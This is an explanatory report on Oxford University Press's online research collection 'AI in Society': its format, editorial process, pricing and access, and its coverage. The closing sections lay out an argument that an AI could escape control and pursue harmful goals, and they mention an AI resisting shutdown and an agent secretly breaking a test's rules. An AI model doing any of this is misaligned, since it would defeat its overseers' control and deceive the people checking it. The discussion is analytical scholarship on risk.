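# Oxford Intersections: AI in Society, an online research collection from Oxford University Press

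## What is AI in Society, and how does it differ from a handbook or a journal?

*Oxford Intersections: AI in Society* is an online-only collection of research articles on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects society. The articles are peer-reviewed, meaning other experts assess each one before publication. Oxford University Press (OUP) launched the collection on 20 March 2025, and the legal scholar Philipp Hacker oversees it as General Editor. It is part of the Oxford Intersections series. Each collection in the series, called an "Intersection", gathers research from several disciplines on one large social problem. Readers access the series through OUP's platform Oxford Academic, which also hosts its journals and scholarly books.

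OUP, which publishes the Intersections, is a department of the University of Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University Press*, a group of delegates from the academic staff oversees the press, meets fortnightly in term and authorises its publications. The press has more than 5,000 employees and an annual turnover above £800 million. The General Editor and the section editors plan the contents of an Intersection, and each section editor is a scholar responsible for one thematic part.

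Hacker has held the Chair for Law and Ethics of the Digital Society at European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), Germany, since September 2020, according to Hacker's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). The chair is part of the university's European New School of Digital Studies. The school's *Chair for Law and Ethics of the Digital Society* lists the regulation of emerging technologies, particularly AI, first among Hacker's research areas, ahead of contract law and data protection.

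Hacker (2025) set out the collection's aims in *Approaching AI research and its impact from all angles*, published on the day of the launch. Hacker wants the collection to be "a reliable reference point for ongoing debates" on how to align new technology with fundamental rights and the values of society. It should also focus particularly on generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and other content, and look beyond the usual view from Europe and North America. The collection calls the regions outside those two the Majority World, because most people live there. The first aim is somewhat at odds with the form of the work, because reference works usually summarise what a field knows, whereas AI in Society publishes new research, on which scholars disagree.

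### From announcement to launch

Oxford University Press (OUP) announced the series on 6 September 2023. In *Oxford Intersections* (2023), it named six topics for launch in 2024: AI in Society and Culture, Borders, Food Security, Place and Space, Racism by Context, and Social Media. A General Editor for each topic would bring together scholars from different disciplines, who would add new research "on an ongoing basis". OUP also sought contributors in the announcement, so at least part of the writing had yet to be done.

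The first Oxford Intersections collections were due in 2024 but appeared in early 2025. On 20 March 2025, Oxford University Press announced in *Exploring topical global issues with original, interdisciplinary research* (2025) that two were live, AI in Society and Racism by Context. The AI collection's title no longer included "and Culture", though one of its eleven sections still covered culture. OUP scheduled four more Intersections for 2025 and 2026 and mentioned over 30 more to follow.

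A year later the series had four open topics with over 300 articles in total, according to Oxford University Press' *Celebrating one year of Oxford Intersections* (2026). The number of topics has since risen to six. *Explore Complex Issues from Every Angle*, an undated Oxford University Press page for libraries, lists AI in Society, Racism by Context, Borders, Social Media in Society and Culture, Gender Justice, and Environmental Change and Human Experience, with Cultures of Waste and Climate Adaptation "coming soon". Four of the six topics from 2023 are therefore open, one of them under a longer name. Neither Place and Space nor Food Security is on the list, even as a coming topic. At the first year's pace of four collections, thirty more would take seven or eight years.

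Nearly all of this history comes from the publisher. The Bookseller, which covers the book trade, reported the 2023 announcement largely in OUP's own words, and InPublishing did the same for the launch in *OUP publishes new research collection*. The dates and titles are easy to check, but neither outlet independently tested the claims about what the series will do for researchers and policymakers.

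### Encyclopaedia, handbook, journal

In its *Call for Papers* on AI and work, which has a deadline of 31 August 2026, Oxford University Press (OUP) describes AI in Society as a collection of original research articles, each about as long as a journal article. The editors plan the collection's structure in advance, and it makes use of the digital medium. OUP says the collection "is not a handbook or an encyclopaedia". It also publishes handbooks, encyclopaedias and journals, and its descriptions of them show how they differ from AI in Society.

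The encyclopaedia is the easiest to distinguish from AI in Society. Under Oxford University Press' *Contributor Guidelines* (2011) for the Oxford African American Studies Center, an online reference site, editors choose each entry's headword and set its length, anywhere from 500 to over 9,000 words. Entries have no footnotes because they are meant to summarise the state of knowledge. On disputed questions, authors should present all the significant sides and reflect "the consensus of interpretation, or lack of it". OUP does ask for original scholarship, but mainly to discourage authors from reusing text from earlier articles. A journal would be a better place for a new and contentious thesis.

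An Intersection is harder to distinguish from a handbook. In *Oxford Handbooks*, Oxford University Press defines the series as up-to-date surveys of research, in essays that it commissions from leading figures and that examine the direction of debates. In an older flyer, *Oxford Handbooks Online*, the publisher also said that the articles "reveal original arguments and concepts", so originality alone cannot separate an Intersection from a handbook.

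*The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (Bullock, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a closely related OUP book, has 49 chapters in nine sections on how governments, companies and others should direct and restrain AI. The sections are ordered roughly like a course. The first opens with an overview by Allan Dafoe, and the second covers values such as fairness, privacy and accountability. Later sections cover regulation, implementation, public opinion and economics, and the last is on international politics. One or two of the seven editors are named for each section, so they divide the work much as the section editors of an Intersection do. The Indian edition has 1,096 pages, or about 22 per chapter.

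Some of those chapters have titles that suggest plain surveys, such as "Fairness" and "Technological Unemployment". Others look more like proposals. Brian Higgins writes on the legal elements of a permit programme for AI, and Toby Shevlane on "structured access", in which a developer lets people use an AI system under controls without handing over the system itself. Still, Kevin Macnish, reviewing the handbook for the *Computer Law & Security Review*, recommended it as a starting point for undergraduates and newcomers to the field. A book of 49 chapters with one editorial plan suits that purpose better than a collection of several hundred research articles would.

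Bullock and colleagues' handbook was also online well before it was printed. When librarians at Princeton University catalogued it in February 2022, it was still in development, and chapters went up one at a time as they passed review. The librarians filed it under "Databases", with a starting year, no closing year and a monthly frequency. For about two years, until the printed book came out in April 2024, the handbook worked much like an Intersection, as a growing set of reviewed articles within a plan. The printed edition then fixed the contents, and the Indian edition of October 2025 has the same 49 chapters.

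AI in Society resembles a journal in the kind of article it publishes. OUP wants new manuscripts of 6,000 to 10,000 words. *Preparing your materials*, from Cambridge University Press, gives the same range for research articles in one of its journals, *Computational Humanities Research*. AI in Society differs from a journal in how it is planned. A journal's editors mostly choose among the papers that authors send, and one issue need not be related to the next. The exception is the special issue, for which guest editors announce a theme and invite papers on it. An Intersection is perhaps best understood as a very large special issue that stays open for years.

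| | Encyclopaedia entry | Handbook chapter | Journal article | Intersections article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Originality** | Summary of what scholars know and dispute | Critical survey, often with the author's own argument | New research | New research |
| **Length** | 500 to over 9,000 words in OUP's 2011 guidelines | About 22 printed pages in the AI governance handbook | 6,000–10,000 words in the Cambridge example | 6,000–10,000 words |
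| **Who plans the contents** | Editors, who fix topics and lengths | Editors, who commission chapters to a plan | Mostly authors, through what they submit | General Editor and section editors, through commissions and open calls |
| **Ever finished?** | Online, no | Usually, once the book goes to print | The article is; the journal is not | OUP has promised three years of additions |

### What is new in the model

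Most features of Oxford Intersections predate it, although OUP calls it "a new type of resource". By 2019, handbook articles were going online straight after peer review, with monthly updates, and handbook boards had commissioned online-only articles to fill gaps in coverage (Oxford University Press, *Oxford Handbooks Online*, 2019). OUP's research encyclopaedias, which are collections of long overview articles, grow continually. Their editorial boards recommend new topics and their authors revise old entries (Oxford University Press, *Oxford Research Encyclopedias*, 2020).

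Mixing disciplines is not new either. Sophie Goldsworthy, who directs content strategy for OUP's research publishing, has said that the series should "move past our existing disciplinary silos", but the AI governance handbook had already included work by philosophers, economists, lawyers and political scientists.

The collection is new in its scale and in how it combines the two forms. OUP arranges journal-style articles within a planned structure like a handbook's, and can keep adding more because the collection is online. It plans to include around 300 articles in each Intersection, about six times the number of chapters in the handbook, which leaves room for subjects too narrow for a chapter in a general survey. To mark the first anniversary, OUP picked out three articles from AI in Society. Amir Rahdari writes on responsible AI for children in the Majority World, Ariela Tubert and Justin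 Tiehen on whether artificial love can be authentic, and Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza on English in large language models and the risk that cultures grow more alike.

An open collection, however, can lack an article on a subject for years, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the editors thought the subject minor or nobody has written the article yet. The editors of a printed handbook have to decide by a certain date that the coverage is good enough. The articles also need to be read differently from encyclopaedia entries. An author of original research may argue one side of a question and does not have to report the consensus, so a single article in AI in Society deserves about as much trust as a single peer-reviewed journal article. If the collection is to become the reference point that Hacker hopes for, it will need enough articles on the same questions for readers to compare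 them.

It is also unclear how long OUP will keep adding to the collection. In 2023 it said additions would be ongoing. By the launch, it had narrowed this to "over the course of three years", while Hacker wrote of new commissioned contributions "over the coming years". If the three years run from the launch, they end in March 2028. Without additions or revisions after that, AI in Society would be as fixed as a printed handbook, even though a survey of this subject can go out of date within months.

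### Catalogue labels and a similar title

Libraries and universities do not agree on what to call this kind of publication. WorldCat, a shared catalogue of library holdings, describes Hacker's *Oxford intersections. AI in society* (2025) as "Website, English, 2025". Tilburg University's *Oxford Intersections*, a record of one scholar's peer-review work, labels the same publication "Journal". Both labels are partly accurate, since the work exists only on the web and its articles resemble those of a journal, but neither shows that an editor planned the whole collection. A reader who searches a library catalogue only for books, or only for journals, may miss it.

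A more serious confusion is possible with *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI* (2026), which Hacker also edits, with Andreas Engel, Sarah Hammer and Brent Mittelstadt. A bookseller's listing gives it 976 pages and a publication date of 25 August 2026. It covers technical foundations, legal problems such as bias, copyright and liability, and regulation in jurisdictions from the European Union to Brazil and India. The handbook shares a publisher, an editor and much of its subject with AI in Society, but it is a separate work and its chapters are not part of the Intersection.

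The mistake is easy to make because authors circulated chapters of that handbook as free preprints about two years before the book was due. One is Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues' *From Principles to Rules* (2024), on whether regulators should give the developers of the most advanced AI systems broad principles or specific rules. Another is Hacker, Mittelstadt and colleagues' *Generative Discrimination* (2024), which argues that the law should hold both providers and deployers of generative AI liable for discriminatory output. Both preprints carry a note that they are forthcoming in the handbook, and citations should match that note.

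## How are articles chosen, added and sold?

An article in AI in Society can start with an open call or a commission. In an open call, the section editors publish a list of topics and conditions, and anyone who meets the conditions may propose an article. For a commission, the editors privately approach an author they have in mind. At the launch, Hacker planned to commission articles but also invited academics, policymakers and practitioners to suggest topics and articles. OUP does not state in its announcements how many articles came from each.

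### From proposal to publication

For the section on work, Oxford University Press asked for abstracts of no more than 500 words, with a CV, by 31 August 2026. Academics, professionals, practitioners and doctoral students could apply if they held a research degree at master's level or above. The work had to be original and not under consideration elsewhere. The editors were due to reply by 31 October. Authors whose abstracts were accepted have until 28 February 2027 to submit an article of 6,000 to 10,000 words.

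The editors choose articles from a page or so of text and a CV, usually before the article exists, whereas a journal editor normally sees the whole manuscript first. Choosing early helps them cover the topics in their plan and avoid two articles on the same question. But they cannot tell from an abstract whether the evidence will hold up, so most of the quality control is left to peer review.

OUP promises "rigorous" review and refers authors to the series website for more information. In the call, it does not say how many reviewers there are or whether they know the author's name. It also writes that "accepted manuscripts" will go to review, although most journals accept articles only after review. The phrase may just be loose, but it leaves unclear how often reviewers reject articles the editors have already invited.

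The degree requirement excludes some of the practitioners and policymakers Hacker invites to contribute. For example, a trade union official who has negotiated over workplace software for twenty years but has no master's degree could not be an author in the section on work.

Manuscripts are due in March 2027, six months after abstracts. Review, revision and copy-editing follow, and OUP gives no publication date. If those steps took three months, which would be quick, an article submitted on both deadlines would appear nine months after its proposal. Authors may submit earlier.

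Other sections have worked to similar timetables. A call on AI in research and education, posted on PhilEvents, an online calendar for philosophers, asked for abstracts of up to 400 words and articles of 6,000 to 8,000. Abstracts were due on 15 November 2025 and articles on 31 May 2026, six and a half months later. The wait was longer for the section on relationships, whose abstracts were due on 30 April 2024, according to PhilEvents' *CFP*. Nothing from that call could appear until the collection opened almost eleven months later, but later articles do not have to wait for a launch.

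The delay matters more for some articles than for others. An argument about what employers owe their workers will probably be as good after nine months, but a study of how a particular AI system changes jobs may describe a system its developer has since replaced. The call on work invites both kinds, including some articles on "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. For the second kind, it helps to check the date of the data and the version of the system, because the publication date can make the evidence seem newer than it is.

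At the launch, Oxford University Press promised that new research would be "rapidly integrated" during the three years of additions. Continuous publication saves some time because OUP can put each Intersections article online as soon as it is ready, whereas one late chapter can hold up a whole printed volume. But authors still need months to write, and reviewers need time to read. The three years also leave little room for further calls. If they end in March 2028, a call on the same timetable as the one on work would have to close by the end of August 2027 for its manuscripts to arrive in time, and closing then would leave only about three weeks for review.

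### New articles and revised articles

Oxford University Press has promised to add new articles to the collection, but not to revise old ones. In 2023 it announced ongoing additions of new research, and Hacker later promised updates in the form of new contributions. On the first anniversary, the press wrote of "continually developing our published topics", which is vaguer but does not commit it to revising anything. None of these announcements mentions a revised article, and there is no public evidence that an author has updated one.

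The University of Pennsylvania's library catalogue describes the series as "continuously updated", which is true of the series as a whole but does not mean that any particular article has been revised. In OUP's research encyclopaedias, by contrast, authors do revise old entries.

There is a reasonable case for leaving research articles unchanged, since other scholars cite them and a citation is less useful if the text has changed. This is a disadvantage for readers who want current information. If a new law overtakes an article from March 2025, the article stays as it was, and there may not be a newer one on the same point. Older parts of the collection can therefore go out of date even as it grows.

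### How many articles there are

Oxford University Press (OUP) aims to include around 300 articles in each Intersection once it is finished. On the series home page, which the University of Pennsylvania's catalogue quotes from a visit in December 2025, OUP wrote that each topic would reach about 300 "on completion". OUP is less careful on its current sales page, where it tells libraries that each Intersection "brings together around 300 peer-reviewed research articles". Librarians who read only that part could easily think that the collection is already complete, but further down the page OUP gives the figure for the first topics as "over 40 articles" each.

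The lower figure is hardly more helpful, because it is old. Oxford University Press's 2025 sales page, *Research from all angles*, advertised "at least 40 articles" for each of the topics it had just launched. By early December 2026, after more than twenty months of additions, the wording had changed to "over 40".

In March 2026, OUP reported a total of over 300 articles across four Intersections, an average of about 75 each. That would be a quarter of the target after a third of the three years, though two of the four opened later than AI in Society and had less time to grow. OUP did not break down the total. If the other three had at least 40 articles each, AI in Society could have had up to about 180.

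The permanent codes that OUP assigns to articles in AI in Society for citation include numbers that run past 170. The number of published articles may be lower, because a publisher can assign a number to an article that never appears or to an item that is not a research article. If the numbers did roughly match the published articles, the collection would be a little over halfway to its target with a little over half of the three years gone, which is about on schedule. It has more than 40 articles and probably well over 100. OUP could confirm the total by publishing a current figure for each topic.

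### Paying to read

Readers find the articles on Oxford Academic, mostly through a library that has paid for access. The University of Bern's library, for example, warns visitors from outside its network that the database "will not be fully accessible" to them. OUP publishes no price, so libraries fill in a form to get a quote. OUP suggests that anyone who does not control a library's budget recommend the product to a librarian. It has the same policy for digital books, which people who do not represent a library cannot buy, according to Oxford University Press' *Institutional books products*. This is an obstacle for independent researchers and journalists.

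Library consortia, which negotiate on behalf of many libraries, list some of the terms of sale. The Nebraska Library Commission, a US state agency, offers AI in Society for purchase only, whereas Oxford Handbooks Online is available by purchase or subscription. Prices are available on request and depend on the institution's size, in five bands. For universities and colleges, the lowest band covers up to 1,500 full-time-equivalent students and the highest covers more than 40,000. Librarians can also apply for a free 30-day trial.

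People usually speak of a subscription, but some libraries may instead pay once for lasting access. Because the collection is still growing, those libraries need to ask whether the price covers articles that OUP adds later.

Some articles may be free. OUP's anniversary page links to three from AI in Society, but OUP does not say there whether people without a subscription can read them in full. OUP offers open access for its research books in general, which makes a work free to all readers, and a research funder usually pays the fee. OUP does not mention free articles in its announcements of the collection, so the only sure way to check is to try opening the article.

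The other free source is the author's own copy. Oxford University Press's *Author reuse and self-archiving* has a separate rule for Intersections. Twenty-four months after publication, authors may post their full accepted manuscript on their own or their institution's website, or in a subject repository, with a link to the published version. The accepted manuscript is the text after peer review but before copy-editing and typesetting. Authors may not post the published version.

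Contributors to OUP's other edited research books, including handbooks, must wait twelve months and may then share only up to a quarter of their chapter. Intersections authors must wait two years but can then share the whole article. Those whose articles appeared at the launch can post their manuscripts from 20 March 2027. An author who proposed an article on the topic of work in August 2026 and published it in March 2027, the earliest date on that timetable, could post it in March 2029, about two and a half years after the proposal. By then an article about current AI systems will be mainly of historical interest. The policy covers only versions after publication, so it leaves open whether authors may circulate early drafts, as contributors to Hacker's handbook on generative AI did.

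OUP justifies these limits in the same policy by saying that it makes "a substantial investment" in its books, from developing proposals and organising peer review to copy-editing, coding and distribution, and that its rules on re-use make this investment possible and protect against piracy and plagiarism. The argument is partly convincing, because someone has to pay for this work. Charging readers can also benefit authors, since OUP asks for no fee in its call for work, whereas an open-access fee can shut out scholars without a grant unless the publisher waives it. But OUP gives no costs in the policy and does not explain why an Intersections article needs twice the protection of a handbook chapter.

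### Policymakers and the Majority World

Charging for access conflicts most with OUP's aim of reaching policymakers. In 2023 it said that the series was meant "to inform global policy and decision-making", and that it wanted to take new work to a broad readership "as quickly as possible". A parliament or ministry with a good research library can buy access as a university does, but an adviser in a small regulator or campaign group may have no such library, and will find it easier to read a free preprint or a think tank's report. The form for requesting a quote has eight options for the enquirer's job, including librarian, schoolteacher and "Legal Practitioner, Police or Prison Officer", but none for a civil servant or legislator. This suggests that OUP sells mainly to universities and other libraries, though it is weak evidence of OUP's intentions because the same form may be used for many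 products.

Access in the Majority World may depend on whether OUP's existing schemes for poorer countries cover the collection. According to OUP's *Opening the doors to trusted research worldwide* (2025), more than 10,000 institutions in 100 countries can get its journals and online products free or at a reduced price. They get access directly from OUP or through two partners: Research4Life, which provides research to institutions in poorer countries, and EIFL, which negotiates for libraries there.

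Neither Research4Life nor EIFL includes Oxford Intersections in its public list. Research4Life's *Reference Sources* has 94 entries, 31 of them from OUP, but it covers only one category of material, so an Intersection could in principle be in another. EIFL lists 15 OUP resources. Its agreement with OUP, which runs to 31 December 2026, gives 18 countries, including Ghana and Nepal, free access to OUP journals and "a range of online products", and gives another 12 countries discounts. Oxford Handbooks Online is on both lists, so a university in Ghana or Nepal may find an OUP handbook on AI easier to get than AI in Society.

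OUP also waives open access fees for authors from 91 countries, but the waivers apply to its journals. An author from one of those countries who chose AI in Society instead could therefore end up with an article that colleagues at home cannot read. The risk is greatest in the section on the Majority World, for which OUP was still seeking abstracts in January 2025, seven weeks before the launch.

A library in a poorer country can still apply to OUP directly. OUP's *Low and middle income countries initiative* is open to established not-for-profit educational institutions in eligible countries. OUP judges eligibility partly by World Bank rankings and the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income. According to OUP's *Participating products*, these institutions can request online publications as well as journals. A librarian who wants AI in Society could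 ask for it by name, since OUP might grant access even though the collection is not on the partners' lists.

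## What does it cover on governance, law, ethics and risk, and who writes it?

AI in Society opened with eleven sections, none of which has governance, law, ethics or risk in its title. Most sections cover an area of life, such as health, education or work, and the four subjects come up within them. The table summarises Hacker's descriptions from the launch. Its information on labour law comes from a later call for papers, and its information on the regulation of AI in the energy sector comes from a report in InPublishing.

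| Section | Subject | Governance, law, ethics or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood | AI and human identity and consciousness | Rights, responsibilities and moral status |
| Environments | AI's effects on the climate and its use in climate action | Regulation of AI in the energy sector |
| Health and Wellbeing | Medicine, psychological care and emotional support | What makes a life fulfilling |
| Academia and Education | Teaching and adaptive learning | Academic integrity and fair access |
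| Labour | Automation, retraining and the future of work | Labour law and collective bargaining |
| Relationships | AI companions, family life and personal ties | Ethical and legal concerns about companions |
| Business, Industry, and Finance | Changes in commercial and industrial practice | Corporate accountability |
| Governments and Politics | Public administration and elections | Surveillance and democratic safeguards |
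| Conflict | Warfare, cyber-threats and conflict prevention | Moral and strategic questions about AI in war |
| Culture, Art, and Knowledge Work | Creative work and cultural norms | What counts as authorship |
| The Majority World | AI beyond Europe and North America | Inequality and power |

Governance in the usual sense, meaning how public bodies use and restrain AI, falls mainly under Governments and Politics, while law and ethics appear in almost every part of the collection. This suits readers interested in one sector, since a hospital's lawyer, for example, can go straight to Health and Wellbeing. It is less convenient for someone studying a law that applies across sectors, such as the European Union's AI Act, because an article on it could be under business, government or labour.

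### Law in the section on work

The call for papers for the section on work, announced as "Labour", gives the most detail on law. The section's editors are Valerio De Stefano and Hannah Johnston, both at York University in Toronto. De Stefano is a law professor who previously taught labour law at KU Leuven in Belgium. Johnston has a doctorate in geography and teaches in York's School of Human Resources Management. Both used to work for the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, and Johnston still works with trade unions.

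In the call, Oxford University Press asks how AI will change the number and quality of jobs. One group of topics covers the labour market, including which tasks AI will take over and which occupations are at risk in different countries. The other four are mostly about protecting workers. They include how labour law is responding to algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors and evaluates work. They also include union agreements on data and surveillance, and whether workers have a say in the design of AI systems. Discrimination topics include biased recruitment and algorithmic wage discrimination, in which software sets different pay for people doing similar work. The last group covers health and safety, including the stress that constant monitoring causes.

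In the call, the editors also ask how regulation and collective bargaining can guide these changes towards fair outcomes, which assumes that they can. An economist who thinks such rules mostly discourage hiring could still propose an article on the labour market, but would be arguing against that assumption. The articles are not due yet, so the call is evidence only of the editors' interests.

### Persons, friends and honest machines

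Relational accounts of AI personhood hold that whether an AI system is a person depends on how people interact with it and what standing they give it in social life, rather than on a property of its own, such as consciousness, as some philosophers think. In *From Relational Personhood to Genealogies of Illusion*, Romele finds these accounts insufficient. According to the abstract, relational theorists take it as given that people treat AI as a social subject and do not ask what made this possible.

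Romele proposes to answer that question with a genealogy, a critical history of how something came to seem natural. Its central idea is illusion, which Romele treats as a structural feature of how media present things, not a moral failing. Romele traces the illusion to the framing of interactions, to historical techniques of deception, and to economic processes that separate work from the people who do it. Media images, text and sound reinforce it by combining human-like cues with machine-like ones. One example might be a chatbot whose warm voice invites trust and whose instant, exact answers lend it authority. The genealogy adds a political question to the moral and legal ones, about who gains power and who becomes passive when people accept that AI can function as a person.

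A relational theorist could reply that the origin of a practice does not settle whether it is justified. People also came to recognise one another as persons through laws, stories and political struggles, and that history does not make human personhood an illusion. The word "illusion" implies a contrast with real persons. If Romele explains the contrast by something that humans have and machines lack, the argument again depends on intrinsic properties. If every appearance of personhood that passes through media is an illusion, the word does not identify anything specific to AI.

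The reply works less well against a narrower worry in *Dangerous liaisons* (2025), an article in the journal *AI and Society*, which is separate from the OUP collection. Companies design social AI to evoke moral responses, and people often misjudge their moral relations even without such products. A relational theorist therefore needs a further basis for distinguishing relations that confer moral status from those that only seem to. Romele's history could give reasons for suspicion in particular cases, but it would not provide that basis by itself.

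*Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good* (Munn and Weijers, 2025) argues that people can be friends with AI and that some of these friendships are already valuable. According to the abstract, Munn and Weijers propose a more flexible conception of friendship because they think existing theories require features that friendship does not need. They reject four objections: that people cannot see AI as a friend, that such friendships are too unequal to be good, that AI lacks the capacity to be a friend, and that AI displaces more valuable friendships between humans.

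The objection about capacity depends most on how friendship is defined. Someone who thinks that a friend must care about you will suspect that Munn and Weijers are describing something other than friendship. Researchers could partly test the objection about displacement by following users for long enough to see whether they spend less time with other people. Munn and Weijers cite users' experience of emotional support as evidence that the friendships can be good. But a person can have that experience when nobody cares about them, and Romele would presumably ask how the company selling the product had produced it. Munn and Weijers do have practical concerns about how these friendships might spread, and think that governments and corporations may have moral responsibilities as a result.

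If people confide in AI systems, it also matters whether the systems are honest. The philosopher N. G. Laskowski has an article on this listed as forthcoming in the Relationships section. It argues that designers should make conversational AI honest and not merely truthful, according to *'Honest AI' in AI in Society*, a summary by MINT, a research group with which Laskowski is affiliated. Laskowski's theory of honesty centres on vindicating people's expectations.

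Laskowski is partly answering objections from Evans and colleagues, who argued for a truthfulness standard in *Truthful AI* (2021). Under it, AI systems would avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are a broader category than lies and easier to assess. Institutions would evaluate systems before and after release, and developers would use curated data and human interaction to train them to be truthful. Evans and colleagues also warned that political interests could capture the evaluation and turn it into censorship.

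A system can mislead people without saying anything false, for example by listing only a loan's good points. Laskowski and Nathan Robert Howard have since defined acting honestly as "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow", as quoted in the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026). By that definition, an AI agent that secretly broke the rules of a test would be acting dishonestly even if it said nothing.

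Expectations are an awkward standard, though, because people can expect the wrong things, such as flattery or a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel. Laskowski also proposes an approach to alignment inspired by ideal observer theories, which define right and wrong by what a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of. This might help separate good expectations from bad ones, but engineers would still need to work out what such an observer would approve of.

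Laskowski is an assistant professor at the University of Maryland, according to *Nicholas Laskowski*, a profile by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Laskowski's plans there include examining what engineers assume about morality when they try to give AI models a conscience.

### How global is it?

WorldCat describes Hacker's collection as going beyond perspectives centred on Europe or the United States, and its editors as coming from "diverse academic traditions and regions".

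The articles' subjects give it some support. Rahdari's article on responsible AI for children is about the Majority World, and so is Nina-Simone Edwards's article on cybersecurity. In *The Digital Divide Reimagined*, Edwards (2026) argues that differences in digital skills and exposure to cyber-attacks are now as pressing as differences in access to broadband, and that AI often adds new inequalities when companies and governments present it as a remedy for old ones.

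Edwards uses a feminist theory of layered vulnerability, which looks at how several disadvantages combine in a person's life instead of sorting people into fixed vulnerable groups. Security engineers usually use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw in a system, while social scientists use it to mean a person's circumstances. Edwards considers both together. For instance, someone whose old phone no longer gets security updates is in more danger if they also cannot read the warnings on it. Edwards concludes that vulnerability is a structural condition that calls for accountability, inclusive design and investment in infrastructure, which shifts some responsibility from users to those who build and fund the systems. The article's case studies are hypothetical, so they can show how the harms might build up but not how common they are.

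The authors' and editors' affiliations give the claim less support. Hacker works in Germany, De Stefano and Johnston in Canada, Laskowski in the United States, and Munn and Weijers at the University of Waikato in New Zealand. Edwards was a 2025 fellow at New America, a think tank in Washington. The record of Romele's article lists no institution. Of the other seven people, five have posts or fellowships in Europe or North America, and none has a known post in Africa, Asia or Latin America. New Zealand is outside Europe and North America, so it meets the collection's definition of the Majority World, but it is a rich, English-speaking country that most readers would not expect the term to include.

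Seven people are far too few to refute the claim, since a collection of this size must have many more editors and authors. The sample is also skewed, because authors are easier to find when their universities have public repositories and news pages in English. But it includes an article about the Majority World by a fellow at an American think tank, so readers can't infer from a count of topics how many authors work in the Majority World.

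The contributors' disciplines vary less than their subjects. Hacker and De Stefano are legal scholars, Johnston is a geographer, and Munn, Weijers and Laskowski write as philosophers. InPublishing reported that experts "across the humanities and social sciences" curate each Intersection. That suits a collection about society, but it may help explain why technical AI safety has such a small place in the plan.

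### Two meanings of alignment

Hacker uses "align" broadly, to mean bringing technology into line with rights and social values. In AI research, "alignment" usually has the narrower meaning of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. An employer's monitoring software may do exactly what the employer wants and still violate workers' privacy, which would make it aligned in the technical sense but not in Hacker's. Conversely, even if a parliament passes excellent rules on fundamental rights, engineers may be unable to build a system that reliably follows them.

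None of the launch descriptions for the eleven sections mentions loss of control over AI or human extinction. Neither is the main subject of the articles by Romele, Munn and Weijers, Laskowski and Edwards, or of the three that OUP selected for the anniversary. The collection may well contain other articles that cover these subjects.

AI in Society has a section on moral status but none on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. OUP has covered superintelligence in other books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the best-known books on its dangers. Another, Matthew Liao's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), has seventeen essays in four parts, including one part on the long-term impact of superintelligence and one on consciousness and moral status. Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*,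 finds Liao's book still valuable for its insights on both topics.

### The argument about losing control

Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, give the subject a whole chapter of another OUP work, the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*. An existential risk, on most definitions, is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects. Vold and Harris concentrate on extinction. They consider accidents, conflict between states and deliberate misuse, but spend most of the chapter on the control problem, because it is peculiar to AI. They reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

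1. People could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence, including their own.
2. They might then be unable to control it.
3. How intelligent a system is does not determine what its goals are, so its goals might conflict with human values.
4. Whatever its final goal, it would probably adopt certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, that would harm people.
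5. It is therefore possible to build an AI system that threatens humanity's existence.

The older argument for the first step relies on an intelligence explosion, in which a system improves itself and each version designs a better one. Critics ask why a system would do this just because it could. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro answer that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Vold and Harris agree with the philosopher David Chalmers that no argument conclusively rules out obstacles, such as diminishing returns or a shortage of resources. But the danger may not depend on an explosion. People have their own reasons to keep improving AI, and a system with narrower abilities could do enormous damage if it controlled something as important as military decisions.

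Some object to the third step that a superintelligent system would understand morality too well to do anything so terrible. Defenders of the argument usually mean by intelligence only skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. They also appeal to Hume's point that facts alone do not imply what anyone ought to do. That answers the claim that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but it does not show that bad goals are likely, and the argument as a whole establishes only a possibility.

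Vold and Harris see three difficulties with the obvious remedy of giving the system good values from the start: people disagree about values, they state their goals badly, and their values are imperfect anyway. Legal scholars might help with the first, because fundamental rights are a statement of values that many countries have already negotiated, although courts still disagree about how to apply them. Hacker's kind of alignment could therefore contribute to the technical kind, but engineers would still have to get a machine to act on the values.

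Vold and Harris conclude that the control problem poses a "(very) low probability risk", and that any deaths would be an indirect result of a side effect such as the loss of human habitat. The estimate is hard to assess because they say earlier in the chapter that they do not aim to assign probabilities. They also describe the AI systems of the time as limited to "domain-specific applications", whereas general-purpose models now write software, answer legal questions and carry out long tasks as agents. The chapter is therefore more useful for the structure of its argument than for its estimate of the danger.

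### A broad scope or a missing subject?

There is a reasonable case for the collection's broad scope. AI already affects hiring, schooling and companionship, and researchers can study those effects with ordinary evidence. Vold and Harris accept that nobody can verify claims about an unprecedented catastrophe that way. An essay in the magazine Noema describes extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely, and recommends reducing even that risk by working on tangible, pressing problems. *The real existential threat of AI* (2024), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, focuses on how AI affects climate change, a subject that belongs under Environments.

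Working on present problems helps with some future risks more than others. A regulator that learns to inspect recruitment software may be better prepared to inspect more dangerous systems, but making that software fair doesn't teach anyone how to stop a system that resists being switched off. A low probability is not a good reason to leave out a risk that could kill everyone.

The subject has also been publicly debated for years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Two months later, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is unclear which section of AI in Society would help a reader understand that statement.

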